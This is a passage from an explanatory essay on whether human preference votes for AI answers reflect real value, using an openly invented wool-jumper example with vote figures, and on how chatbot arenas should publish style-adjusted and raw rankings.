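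People can misjudge what helps them, so it matters how answers perform in use. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers spent less time coding with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, yet they accepted only 5% of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, against 9% for the smaller model and 15% for GPT-3.5. The gap between the two CodeLlama models could be chance, but acceptance clearly did not rise with the time saved. Programmers' comments suggested that the larger model's suggestions seemed to lack context and that its chat replies were slightly slower.

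Suppose someone asks how to get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper. One model replies in three correct sentences, including advice to use cool water. The other writes a page with headings, a list of supplies and seven numbered steps. One step is to rinse the jumper in hot water, which would probably shrink it. The figures below are invented, with 100 people in each comparison.

| Comparison | People choosing the long or formatted version |
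|---|---:|
| Original answers, ordinary vote | 70 |
| Original answers, after learning that hot water shrinks wool | 20 |
| Hot water corrected to cool, ordinary vote | 66 |
| Corrected long answer, formatted or in plain paragraphs | 75 |
| Corrected long answer, with or without added padding | 35 |
| Corrected long answer or short one, after a warning about formatting | 62 |
| Corrected long answer or short one, after a warning about a made-up influence | 63 |
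| Corrected long answer or short one, after cleaning a jumper with each | 60 |

The original vote is a poor guide to which answer people want, because the number of people choosing the long answer falls from 70 to 20 once they know about the error. When the error is corrected, 66 people still choose the long answer, so most of the people who first chose it liked it for some other reason and had not noticed the hot water. The drop to 20 therefore doesn't show that their liking for the style was a mistake.

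People prefer the formatted version of the same words but reject added padding, so much of the long answer's appeal must come from its layout and extra steps, and little from its length. The warning about formatting has almost no more effect than the made-up warning, and most people still want the long answer after using both answers. In this example, the preference for formatting is a value by all four tests, although the same voters would have ranked a harmful answer first.

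Different results from the same experiment would support a different conclusion. If only 40 people chose the corrected long answer after cleaning a jumper, its layout would have made it look more useful than it was. If only 45 chose it after the warning about formatting, while 63 chose it after the made-up warning, many voters would be rejecting an influence they had not noticed.

The jumper is also an easy case because anyone who follows the bad advice soon sees the result. A wrong answer about history or tax may never cause its reader visible trouble. For such questions, the test of use can show that people enjoyed an answer and acted on it, but someone still has to check the facts.

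### What each explanation implies for rankings

If a preference for style is a value, an arena should publish the raw votes. A ranking that removes the effect of formatting would reflect the preferences of readers who do not care about formatting, and there may be few of them.

If style is a sign of quality, the raw ranking is useful for as long as style still indicates quality. Adjusting the ranking for style becomes more attractive as models learn to produce the style regardless of quality. If the preference for style is a bias, adjustment is right in principle, provided it removes only the bias.

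Real votes probably combine all of these, and neither published ranking can separate them. Suppose a model gains 40 rating points because its answers are longer and more formatted. Experiments might show that 20 of those points come from extra information, 10 from a layout that readers still want after all four tests, and 10 from padding and misplaced trust. The raw ranking would then give the model 10 points too many, and a ranking with full style control could take away 30 too many. An arena that had run the experiments could subtract only the 10 points that came from padding and misplaced trust.

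Until then, the best option is to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, especially because adjustment did not bring the French ranking closer to capability benchmarks. They also recommend that an arena state what its adjustment removes, including any credit for completeness, and monitor whether its rankings lead developers to make answers more conspicuous.

A site that publishes both rankings must still choose a default, because most visitors will look at only one table. Developers will advertise whichever rank is higher. The better default depends on what the ranking is for. Someone looking for a pleasant chatbot can reasonably follow the raw votes, but someone choosing a model for legal research needs evidence from people who checked the answers, which neither ranking contains.

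The case for separating style from accuracy is stronger when developers train models on the votes. A ranking only records a mistaken preference, but a model trained on that preference will repeat the mistake to every user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the preferences people express are information about what matters to them and should not themselves be the target. They discuss training a separate reward model for each value and combining the scores with weights that suit the task. A developer could then choose the layout based on readers' tastes, and judge correctness using only the judgements of people who had checked the facts.
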